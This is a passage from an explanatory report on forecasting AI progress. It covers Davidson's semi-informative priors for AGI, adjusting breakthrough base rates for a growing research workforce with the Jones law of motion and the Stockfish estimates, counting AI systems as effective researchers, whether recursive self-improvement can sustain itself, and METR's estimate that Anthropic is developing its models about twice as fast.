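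The third class was the other ambitious technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. Giving each of them a high chance would predict far more major inventions per decade than history has produced, so he set a rough upper limit of 1/100. The fourth was notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year, a rate that would give AGI a 6% chance by 2036.

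Davidson thought the conjectures had the best data but were the least informative about AGI, while the technologies most like AGI had few cases or a biased list. Kahneman and Tversky described the same trade-off for a new novel. More data can't resolve it, because the best-documented class may be the wrong one. Reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and called all the arguments behind it fairly weak.

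When several first-trial probabilities seem plausible, a forecaster can use the record of failures to weigh them. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. With one virtual success, the chances of 64 straight failures to develop AGI are 12%, 61% and 94%. After those failures, the weights shift toward the lower probabilities, becoming 7%, 36% and 56%. Davidson found that updating the weights in this way lowers the AGI forecast for 2036 to 5.4%, from 9.5% with fixed weights.

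### Years, researchers or computation

A calendar year is a poor unit for a trial if research effort is growing. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, or as a 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system so far.

He used percentages because he thought each doubling of effort should count about equally. If every researcher-year were a trial, the number of trials per year would grow with the field, and even a thousand years of failure wouldn't lower the forecaster's probability of success in the next year. With percentage increases, a field that grows at a steady rate produces a steady number of trials each year.

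To convert research growth into trials, Davidson counted a year of growth at a typical field's rate as one calendar-year trial. He set that rate at about 4.3%, the annual growth in the number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. His preferred source suggested that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, so each year counted as 2.6 trials. That makes 164 failures by 2020 and 41 new trials by the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success by then is 41 / (299 + 164 + 41), or 8%.

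So having 2.6 times as many trials only about doubles the forecast. Faster growth means more future attempts, but also more attempts that have already failed.

For computation, he relied on an OpenAI analysis of image recognition. Better methods had cut the computation needed for the same result by a factor of 44 in seven years, during which total researcher-years had roughly doubled. A factor of 44 is about 5.5 doublings, so he treated a 1% increase in research effort as worth about 5% more computation. Spending on large training runs was rising and computation was getting cheaper, so this definition produced many more trials. Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives these results for AGI by the end of 2036:

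| Trial definition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-year | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The estimate for computation is also higher partly because Davidson gave half the weight to a late start, when developers first used roughly as much computation as it would take to run a human brain for two weeks. Without the late start, his central estimate was about 10%.

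He combined the three definitions, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived, so his estimate excluded everything that AI systems could do. He noted that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would lower the 8% to 4.6%. A forecaster in late 2026 also has five more years of evidence about AI capabilities, and that evidence matters far more than the number of years without AGI.

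### The trouble with a "first trial"

Some readers rejected the whole set-up, arguing that AI research had no identifiable first trial and that its chance of success wasn't constant. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb, however many of them tried, because they lacked the materials and the theory. For most inventions, the chance is near zero at first and rises as the prerequisites become available. On this view, the "chance of AGI in 1957" is close to zero and can't be used to estimate the chance in 2036.

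Davidson accepted that assuming a constant chance is unrealistic. Part of his reply is that the first trial needn't refer to any real attempt. A forecaster can first choose a longer period and decide how likely success is within it, then set the first-trial probability to match. Suppose someone thinks there was a 10% chance of AGI within the first 20 years. With one virtual success, the first-trial probability must be 1/181 for yearly trials or 1/2161 for monthly trials. After 64 years of failure, both give a 6.2% chance for the next 16 years, so changing the trial length from a year to a month doesn't change the forecast.

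This answers the complaint about the unit of time, but not the one about prerequisites. To address prerequisites, Davidson built models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of AGI began very low and then rose, as the critics said it should. After about 50 years it was within a factor of two of the chance in the simple model, as long as both models gave the same chance of success in the first century. The results were close because neither model assumed anything about how many steps remained, so as far as the forecaster knew, there might be only one.

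A forecaster who knows something about the remaining steps can reach a very different answer. If one step remains, and researchers have failed at it for 64 years, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of completing it in the next 16 years. If three independent steps remain, each with the same record, the chance of completing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Independence is a strong assumption, since a new tool might solve all three at once, but the example shows how much the model leaves out. Davidson's reply works for someone who has no idea how much is left to do, but the critics are right that most forecasters know more than that.

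### What a base rate leaves out

A base rate can't identify the next breakthrough, and its usefulness depends on how closely the past cases match the event being forecast. The nine-method count from 2012 to 2025 gave rates of 0.57 a year for methods that spread to one area of AI and 0.21 for methods that spread to two. Over the 18 months in Greenblatt's forecast, these rates would give probabilities of 58% and 27%, compared with 14% for his rate. The gaps between these probabilities are larger than any that the different priors produced for the same period. Before choosing a prior, a forecaster should check that the counted events would change the answer to the question.

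An event that belongs to the right class may still have a small or slow effect. Greenblatt expected even large breakthroughs to raise performance gradually, as researchers learn how to use the new method and collect the data it needs. A breakthrough in March 2027 could qualify for the count and still come too late to produce powerful AI by April.

Finally, conditions may have changed since the past cases. AI research has grown enormously, and AI systems now do some of it. This growth should raise the base rate of breakthroughs above a fixed size. But Greenblatt noted that it could lower the base rate of jumps above the trend, because good and bad luck average out in a larger field, though less so if a few results account for most of the progress.

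## Adjusting the rate for a growing number of researchers

A past rate of one breakthrough a decade was achieved with the number of researchers working at the time. If four times as many people work on AI in future, that rate could be too low. The size of any error depends on how often the new researchers repeat each other's work and whether the easier ideas have already been found. A forecaster also needs to know how fast the workforce is growing, and the available measures differ widely.

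### Measuring the workforce

Nobody has a complete list of AI researchers, so forecasters count something related to them, such as papers, conference visitors or company staff.

| Measure | Period | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications worldwide | 2013 to 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9% |
| Attendance at the NeurIPS conference | 2010 to 2025 | 19-fold | 22% |
| Papers submitted to the ICLR conference | 2023 to 2026 | 4-fold | 59% |
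| Anthropic's staff | Late 2023 to June 2026 | 17-fold | About 200% |

The publication count, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covers every English-language computer science publication that a classifier labels as AI. It rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. The other measures are much narrower. Attendance at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, rose from 1,354 in 2010 (NeurIPS, 2025) to about 26,400 in 2025 (Stanford HAI). ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, received 4,955 papers for 2023 and 19,797 for 2026, according to *Record-Breaking Submissions*, a forum post by root. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, and Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) puts its staff at roughly 5,000 in June 2026.

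The different periods explain only part of the gap. AI publications rose by 6.3% in 2024, while submissions to ICLR 2025, made that autumn, rose by 60%. Five more years of growth at the long-run rates in the table would multiply publications by 1.5 and ICLR submissions by 10.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that a narrow measure of a new field often grows faster because it starts from a lower base. Someone who moves from robotics to language models adds to the count of language-model researchers but not to the count of AI researchers, so the two counts can grow at different rates and both be correct.

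None of the measures in the table is a count of researchers. One person can submit several papers, and authors often resubmit a rejected paper to the next conference. Company headcounts include lawyers and sales staff. Stanford HAI does count people, and reports 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, but the underlying data leave out China, which publishes more AI research than any other country.

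Research effort can also be measured by spending, adjusted for wages. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Spending has quadrupled, but it would pay for 1,000 scientists in both years. Even wage-adjusted spending can overstate growth in research effort, because new hires may be less productive than the people already in the field.

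The best measure of the workforce covers the people who could have produced the breakthroughs in the past count. For methods that anyone with a few graphics processors could have discovered, that group is a large part of the field. For advances in training the largest models, it may be the research staff of a handful of companies. The forecaster needs to use the same measure for the past and the future. Dividing a past count by the number of all AI researchers and then projecting it with Anthropic's hiring would produce a meaningless forecast.

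### Duplicated work

Doubling the number of researchers doesn't usually double the number of discoveries, because some of the added researchers find what others would have found anyway. A model of random search shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose D discoveries are within reach, and researchers make N successful attempts, each of which lands on one of the D discoveries at random. The chance that one attempt misses a given discovery is 1 − 1/D, so the chance that all N miss it is (1 − 1/D)^N. When D is large, this is very close to e^(−N/D). Writing m for N/D, the average number of hits per discovery,

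share of discoveries found = 1 − e^(−m)

Price's account of multiple discovery uses this model with m equal to 1, which means that researchers find 63% of what is within reach. With twice as many researchers, m is 2 and they find 86%. The number of discoveries rises by only 37% because most of the additional hits duplicate something that somebody else has found.

| Average hits per discovery (m) | Share found | Share found with twice the researchers | Increase in discoveries | λ at the starting point |
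|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 10% | 95% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 63% | 61% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 37% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 86% | 98% | 14% | 0.31 |

The last column gives the duplication exponent, λ (lambda), which is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort rises by 1%. In this model it equals m / (e^m − 1). It is close to 1 when researchers rarely duplicate each other's work and falls towards 0 as the field becomes crowded.

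The evidence on multiple discovery suggested a mean near 0.05 for ordinary results and near 1 for famous ones. If these figures are roughly right, extra researchers produce ordinary papers almost in proportion to their numbers but increase the number of major breakthroughs much less. A forecaster who estimated λ from the number of publications would be too optimistic about breakthroughs.

The model assumes that researchers search at random, but in practice they read each other's work and avoid problems already solved, which raises λ. They also crowd into fashionable problems, which lowers it. The model also holds D fixed, although one discovery often brings others within reach. The model therefore gives a reason to expect λ to be below 1, but it is a poor way to estimate λ.

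### How past progress slows later progress

Duplication would reduce the benefit of extra researchers even if there were always plenty of easy ideas. If the easy ideas run out, there is a separate loss. The economist Charles Jones combined the two effects in 1995 in what Erdil and colleagues call the Jones law of motion:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI training, and I is research effort. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall speed. The difficulty exponent, β (beta), determines how strongly past progress slows later progress. If β is 0, a given number of researchers can raise A by the same percentage every year indefinitely. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

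Suppose a field has λ = 0.5 and β = 1, and A doubles every ten years. Each doubling halves A^(−β), so I^λ has to double to keep growth at the same pace. Because λ is 0.5, the number of researchers has to quadruple every decade, growing by about 15% a year, to keep technology growing by about 7% a year.

In general, steady growth requires I^λ to rise as fast as A^β. Multiplying each growth rate by its exponent gives

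λ × (growth rate of I) = β × (growth rate of A)

Therefore, in the long run, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r, which is 0.5 in the example. If the workforce stopped growing, A would continue to rise, but by a smaller percentage every year.

Suppose a forecaster counts breakthroughs over a decade in which the workforce grew steadily, and expects it to keep growing at the same pace. If growth in A is also steady, and each breakthrough multiplies A by a similar factor, the right forecast is the old base rate without adjustment, because the growth in researchers was already needed to produce that rate. Davidson's researcher-year trials have the same property. The rate needs adjusting when the workforce starts to grow faster or slower than it did during the period of the count.

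The count of AI methods from 2012 to 2025 is consistent with this but can't establish it. Of the eight methods that passed the looser threshold, five date from the first seven years and three from the last seven, even though AI publications more than doubled from 2013 to 2024. If the true rate had doubled between the two halves, the chance of three or fewer of the eight falling in the second half would still be about 9%. The newest methods have also had less time to pass the threshold.

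### Chips, crops and the wider economy

The best-known evidence that β is above 0 is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They measured research effort as the number of researchers that an industry's research budget could have hired. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for half a century, and they found that maintaining this pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

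The same pattern appears in farming. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reports that corn and soybean yields grew no faster even though research on them increased greatly. Research effort rose more than 20-fold counting only breeding and genetic engineering, and 6-fold counting research on pesticides and fertilisers as well. Because the narrow measure grew faster, it gives a value of r about 40% lower than the broad one for the same crops. A forecaster who combined the broad measure's r with the narrow measure's growth would overestimate the rate of progress by a factor of about 1.7.

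There were exceptions. For cotton and wheat, research effort stayed roughly constant for long periods while yields grew at a constant rate. In medicine, years of life saved per clinical trial or published paper held steady or rose at times, mostly before 1990, but fell in the long run.

For the US economy as a whole, A is usually measured by total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour, capital and other inputs. It grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an r of about 0.27. For chips, research effort rose 18-fold over about 45 years, or 6.6% a year, while density grew by 35% a year, so r was about 5. Chip research became much harder in the sense that Bloom and colleagues meant, but each 1% increase in researchers still went with about a 5% increase in density.

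Critics have argued that these measures miss much of what researchers do, such as designing chips that use less energy or developing crops that resist drought or pests. Clancy accepts the point but doubts that it explains the whole decline. For corn research to have stayed as productive as before, the share of it aimed at higher yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%, depending on how broadly one measures effort.

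A different criticism is that most progress comes from new kinds of technology rather than improvements to old ones. For example, breeding faster horses may have become harder, but people invented cars. This could apply to AI, where the move from LSTMs to Transformers did more for efficiency than years of refinements to either. Bloom and colleagues' medical data are a partial answer, because the research needed to save a year of life increased even though the data cover a series of new treatments, including antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy.

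### Constant effort and constant gains

Whether ideas are getting harder to find also depends on what counts as constant progress. From 1980 to 2008, the amount of US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and in Clancy's simplified account corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from around 100 to around 150. The annual percentage gain therefore fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would call this a decline in research productivity. Others reply that researchers who add the same number of bushels every year are as productive as before.

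Bloom and colleagues used percentages because, in standard models of economic growth, researchers get better equipment as the economy grows, so a constant number of them should make larger and larger absolute improvements. On this view, researchers who still add only 1.5 bushels a year, despite faster computers and more knowledge, have become less productive.

In the Jones law, the two standards correspond to different values of β. Constant research effort produces constant percentage growth if β is 0 and constant absolute gains if β is 1. If β is above 1, even the absolute gains shrink. Assuming that λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of β for the US economy was 3.1, which fails both standards. On the same assumption, an r of 5 for chips means a β of about 0.2. With a constant number of researchers, the absolute gains in chips would have increased, but percentage growth would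 have slowed.

A forecaster has to use a β that fits the threshold for a breakthrough, but doesn't have to settle what "harder" means. Suppose a breakthrough in corn is an increase of 15 bushels per acre. If constant research adds 1.5 bushels a year, it produces a breakthrough every ten years. If a breakthrough is instead a 15% increase, it takes ten years from a yield of 100 bushels and 15 years from 150. A threshold such as "at least halves the computation needed" is a percentage threshold, so the decline in percentage growth is what matters for AI.

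### Machine learning and other large fields

In a 2020 master's thesis, Tamay Besiroglu used Bloom and colleagues' approach to study machine learning. He measured effort by the number of different authors publishing on a topic, and progress by scores on standard benchmarks, including 56 measures for computer vision. According to Clancy, research effort in computer vision rose about tenfold but progress did not speed up, so improvement per researcher fell by roughly 90%. The results for language and machine learning on graphs were similar.

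Some of that fall may come from the ceiling on accuracy scores, which a measure of efficiency avoids. Erdil and colleagues took an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance in computer vision halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and compared it with the growth in the number of authors. Their central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. This doesn't contradict the thesis, because efficiency can grow faster than the workforce, as it did for chips, and still depend on a growing workforce to maintain its pace.

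Large fields may also progress more slowly. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) found in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that the list of most-cited papers changes more slowly as a field grows. According to the essay *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, they studied 90 million papers and concluded that new work has more trouble challenging established ideas when researchers publish a great deal. People may rely on papers they already know when there are thousands of new ones to choose from.

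If this happens in AI, a larger workforce could produce more good ideas while each idea has a smaller chance of attracting notice. A forecaster who counts only the field's most-cited papers as breakthroughs could then see the rate fall. A threshold based on measured efficiency is less vulnerable because anyone can test a new method. But someone still has to choose to test that method over others, and a forecaster can't tell from citations how often good methods go untested.

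### Why λ and β are hard to separate

A forecaster needs λ to predict the effect of a sudden increase in researchers, but historical data usually give a much better estimate of r, the ratio of λ to β, than of λ itself.

In a hypothetical field, the workforce has grown by a steady 4% a year and technology by a steady 2%. This record fits λ = 1 and β = 2 just as well as λ = 0.5 and β = 1, because r is 0.5 in both cases. If the workforce suddenly quadrupled, progress would at first be four times as fast under the first pair of values and twice as fast under the second. More years of steady growth would not show which pair is right. The forecaster would need data from just after an abrupt change in the workforce, before technology had time to catch up.

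The US economy comes close to this example. Bloom and colleagues had 67 yearly observations, and the correlation between technology and research effort was 0.974. When two series are correlated, the number of observations useful for separating their effects is multiplied by 1 minus the square of the correlation. Erdil and colleagues therefore calculate 67 × (1 − 0.974²), or about 3 useful observations. That is far too few to estimate λ and β separately, although the full record is still informative about r.

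When Erdil and colleagues fitted both exponents anyway, they estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. This is so imprecise that the effect of research could be very large, yet they could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, meaning no effect. They conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research affects productivity at all, and that anyone who believes it does must have other reasons. This is a fair criticism of relying on the data alone, but three useful observations would probably fail to detect even a strong effect, so the result isn't evidence that researchers make no difference.

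Input measures often fail this test for more ordinary reasons too, such as leaving out research in neighbouring fields, better equipment, or the computing power available for experiments. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because it depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to add this up. AI forecasters have a similar problem, since progress depends on chip designers and data centre engineers as well as people who publish about AI.

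### What happened with Stockfish

The chess program Stockfish provides unusually good data. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers, and the records show how many tests they completed each day. Erdil and colleagues used these tests to measure effort. For A, they used the program's efficiency, counting each 100-point gain in its chess rating as a doubling of efficiency. They had 255 measurements from 2013 to 2024, and effort varied enough for them to estimate the exponents separately.

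Their estimates were 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07, which put r at 0.83. Doubling the number of tests would therefore speed up progress by about 31% at first. The hypothesis that testing had no effect did poorly here, with a p-value of 0.004. (If testing really had no effect, a result this strong would occur about 4 times in 1,000.)

That still doesn't prove that more testing caused faster progress. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the prospect of progress is partly causing the testing. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but didn't find one.

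Dividing the growth rates would have overstated r. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23% a year, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The division works when both series have settled into steady growth. A young project can improve much faster than its long-run rate while the easy gains last, so dividing the rates can make its returns look too high.

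In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues had to use a model that allows for sudden jumps, and even then few of their simulated histories contained one as large. To check the model's predictions, they fitted it to the first 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, choosing the split so that the jump fell in the first part. A model fitted only to the years before the jump would have treated progress as smooth. Someone forecasting Stockfish's progress in 2019 could have had good estimates of λ and β and still given far too little weight to the possibility of such a large jump.

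### Adjusting a rate of one breakthrough a decade

Suppose the past rate is 0.1 breakthroughs a year and the workforce is now four times its average size over the period used to estimate that rate. Before any adjustment for ideas getting harder to find, the new rate is 0.1 × 4^λ breakthroughs a year, and the chance of at least one breakthrough in a year is 1 − e^(−rate).

| λ | New rate per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
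|---|---|---|
| 0 (no effect) | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 33% |

Quadrupling the workforce makes a breakthrough in the next year more than three times as likely if λ is 1, but less than 1.5 times as likely if λ is 0.25. Most data sets give poor estimates of λ, so a forecaster would do better to report several rows of this table than to pick one.

A forecaster has to compare the future workforce with the average workforce during the past period. If the workforce grew by 20% a year for a decade, it ended the decade at about 2.2 times its average size. If it then quadrupled, it would be almost nine times that average, so a forecaster who used four would understate the change.

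The next step is to allow for ideas getting harder to find. If a breakthrough multiplies A by a fixed factor, the rate also has to be multiplied by A^(−β), where A is technology relative to its level when the old rate applied. With Stockfish's exponents, four times the effort raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.17. The rate falls to 0.12 by the time efficiency has doubled, and it is back to 0.1 when efficiency has improved 3.1-fold, because the additional effort then only offsets the greater difficulty.

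This break-even point is 4^r, so a forecaster can calculate it without knowing λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues' estimates of r give the following:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Improvement after which a fourfold workforce only restores the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | 1.4-fold |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 3.1-fold |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 | 4.5-fold |
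| Computer vision | 1.4 | 7-fold |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 9-fold |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 136-fold |

Each of the last four estimates relies on a single figure for efficiency growth and on Erdil and colleagues' prior assumptions. Their 90% interval for computer vision puts the break-even point anywhere from 3-fold to 29-fold, so the table is more useful for showing how much r matters than for choosing its value.

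In AI, an improvement of this size may not take long. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given performance halves every eight months. At that pace, efficiency improves 3.1-fold in 13 months and 7-fold in less than two years. If that pace still holds, and r for language models is similar to r for Stockfish or computer vision, a single large increase in the workforce would raise the rate of breakthroughs for only a year or two. Keeping the rate higher for a decade would require the workforce to continue growing.

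The adjustment matters most for short forecasts made soon after a surge in hiring. In a long forecast, the future growth of the workforce matters more than its present size. A forecaster who multiplies the old rate by four and keeps it there for ten years will probably expect too many breakthroughs.

### Computing power for experiments

An AI researcher usually needs to train a model to test an idea. If a laboratory quadruples its number of researchers but buys no more chips, each researcher has a quarter as much computing power for experiments, and can either run smaller ones or wait for chips to become free.

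Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 151 deep learning models for computer vision published from 2012 to 2021. They compared each model's performance with the computing power it used and with its authors' skill, estimated from their publications. The results implied that a company doing deep learning research in a competitive market would rely on capital, such as computers, about five times as heavily as US science and engineering research does. Equipment and software accounted for about 6% of spending in that wider field in 2020.

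The study measured model performance, which improves with larger training runs even without new ideas, so it can't give the exact exponent for the computing power used in experiments. But it suggests that counting researchers leaves out far more in deep learning than in most of science.

Suppose research effort is the square root of the number of researchers multiplied by the square root of the computing power available for experiments. Quadrupling both quadruples effort, and with a λ of 0.5 the one-year chance in the example is 18%, as before. Quadrupling only the researchers doubles effort, and the chance falls to 13%. If the computers were already running at full capacity and every useful experiment needed a fixed amount of computing power, adding researchers would leave the chance at 9.5%. The extra researchers might still help by choosing better experiments, an effect this formula doesn't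 include.

Computing power has grown much faster than most measures of the workforce. Stanford HAI reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. But much of that capacity runs models for customers, and a company can take chips away from research when demand rises, so a forecaster would ideally track the computing power used for experiments.

The distribution of computing power also matters. If the next major advance shows most of its advantage in large training runs, as the Transformer did, one more laboratory that can afford such a run may do more to bring it closer than a thousand more researchers with small budgets.

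## Counting AI systems as part of the research workforce

A laboratory can also use its chips to run AI systems that write code, set up experiments and analyse results. A headcount leaves out this labour, which can grow faster than any company can hire. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reports that the average contributor at Anthropic produced 2.5 times as much code in late 2025 as in 2021 to 2024, 5.8 times as much in early 2026 and 8 times as much in the second quarter. A headcount would have given each contributor the same weight throughout.

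### Effective researchers

The alternative is to count effective researchers, meaning human researchers plus AI systems, weighted by how much research each contributes. A simple formula for the AI part is

N = K × C^γ

where K is inference compute (the computing power that runs trained models, as opposed to training new ones), C is the models' capability, and γ (gamma) sets how much capability matters. A 1% increase in C raises N by about γ%. With suitable units, N is the number of human researchers who would do the same amount of work.

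Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers and its AI systems do the work of another 50 (N = 50), for a total of 150 effective researchers. If it doubles its inference compute without hiring anyone, N rises to 100 and the total to 200. If it instead keeps the same staff and chips but trains a model with twice the capability, and γ is 2, N rises to 50 × 2² = 200 and the total to 300.

Capability has no natural unit. GPT-5's score of 150 on Epoch AI's index doesn't make it 1.5 times as capable as a model that scores 100, so researchers who use such an index estimate the percentage gain in research productivity for each extra point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they improve.

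A more basic problem is that the formula lets quantity replace quality without limit. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and therefore describes AI labour with two quantities: the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and the amount of research each unit of compute produces on those tasks.

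### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose a project takes 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of deciding what to test, and AI can do only the coding. Even if the coding becomes instantaneous, the project still takes 50 hours, so researchers finish at most twice as many projects. If AI could do 90% of the work, they could finish at most ten times as many.

This example assumes that every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. In practice, a team with plenty of coding labour might run more experiments and spend less time choosing between them. Tadepalli's model allows for this with a number σ (sigma), which is 0 when the proportions are fixed and closer to 1 when one kind of work can more easily replace another. With σ = 0.5, which keeps the arithmetic simple, the formula for research capacity is

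R = 1 / [α²/N + (1 − α)²/L]

where L is the number of human researchers, N is the AI labour in researcher-equivalents, and α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do. The formula holds until α reaches N / (L + N). Beyond that point, R is simply L + N.

For a laboratory with 100 human researchers, this gives:

| Share of tasks AI can do | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Unlimited N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
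| 50% | 200 | 364 | 396 | 400 |
| 75% | 200 | 842 | 1,468 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 200 | 1,099 | 5,525 | 10,000 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour less than doubles research capacity, because people can't do the other half fast enough. When N is only 100, a more capable model adds nothing, because the same small amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Large gains require both more AI labour and models that can do more of the tasks. If AI could do only half of the tasks, a forecaster who added 100 people to 10,000 AI equivalents and reported 10,100 effective researchers would overstate capacity about 25 times.

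The ceiling in the last column is L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), and it depends heavily on σ. When AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling is twice the human workforce with fixed proportions (σ = 0), four times with σ = 0.5, and 5.9 times with σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code gives some evidence against fixed proportions. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, they could have used at most twice as much code as before, but they produced eight times as much. This argument works only if the new code is about as useful as the old. Kwa gives several reasons to doubt that, including that AI writes longer programs and that some of the code is for projects nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

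### Whether AI labour can keep accelerating itself

Better AI methods produce more capable models, which can help find still better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines when this loop would accelerate progress even if the number of people and the amount of computing power stayed constant. This happens only if the loop is strong enough to overcome β, the slowdown as easier ideas run out.

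Suppose β is 0.6, so a 1% improvement in efficiency lowers the growth rate by 0.6%. If the improvement also makes AI researchers productive enough to raise the growth rate by 0.4%, the rate still falls by 0.2%. If it raises the growth rate by 0.7%, the rate rises by 0.1% overall, and the next improvement comes sooner.

The paper estimates that the acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point increase in Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from reported speed-ups among AI engineers gives a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared. If the index rises by 14 points a year, productivity would grow 3.3-fold a year at 9% a point and 7.1-fold at 15%. The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain the acceleration but has been getting stronger.

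Tadepalli's result is closer to even odds. In this model, each doubling of total past research has to more than double both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling set by human-only tasks. Tadepalli estimates that the labour supply doubles 1.07 times (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the ceiling 3.45 times (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that sampled each input from its uncertainty distribution.

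The estimates differ partly because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assesses whether the loop is strong enough now, while Tadepalli asks whether past trends would eventually make it strong enough. Tadepalli's model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so its 49% estimate is too high for anyone who expects those shortages to matter. The most useful missing number is how quickly AI becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do. The acceleration sustained itself in none of the fifth of simulations where this rate was lowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it was highest.

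### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on whether AI labour has already sped up a laboratory. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

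METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR judged that most of these alternatives fit about equally well. The wider range therefore describes the uncertainty better, and its lower end would mean hardly any acceleration.

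Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Including unreleased models raised the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, with the same pace before and after. The newer internal models make a lasting change in pace more likely, and forecasters should extend only a lasting change into the future.

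Drawing also on interviews and other internal data, METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can easily miss the restriction to well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), begins by reporting that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly, and mentions the restriction only later.

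### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On one reading, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, and everything else alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these.

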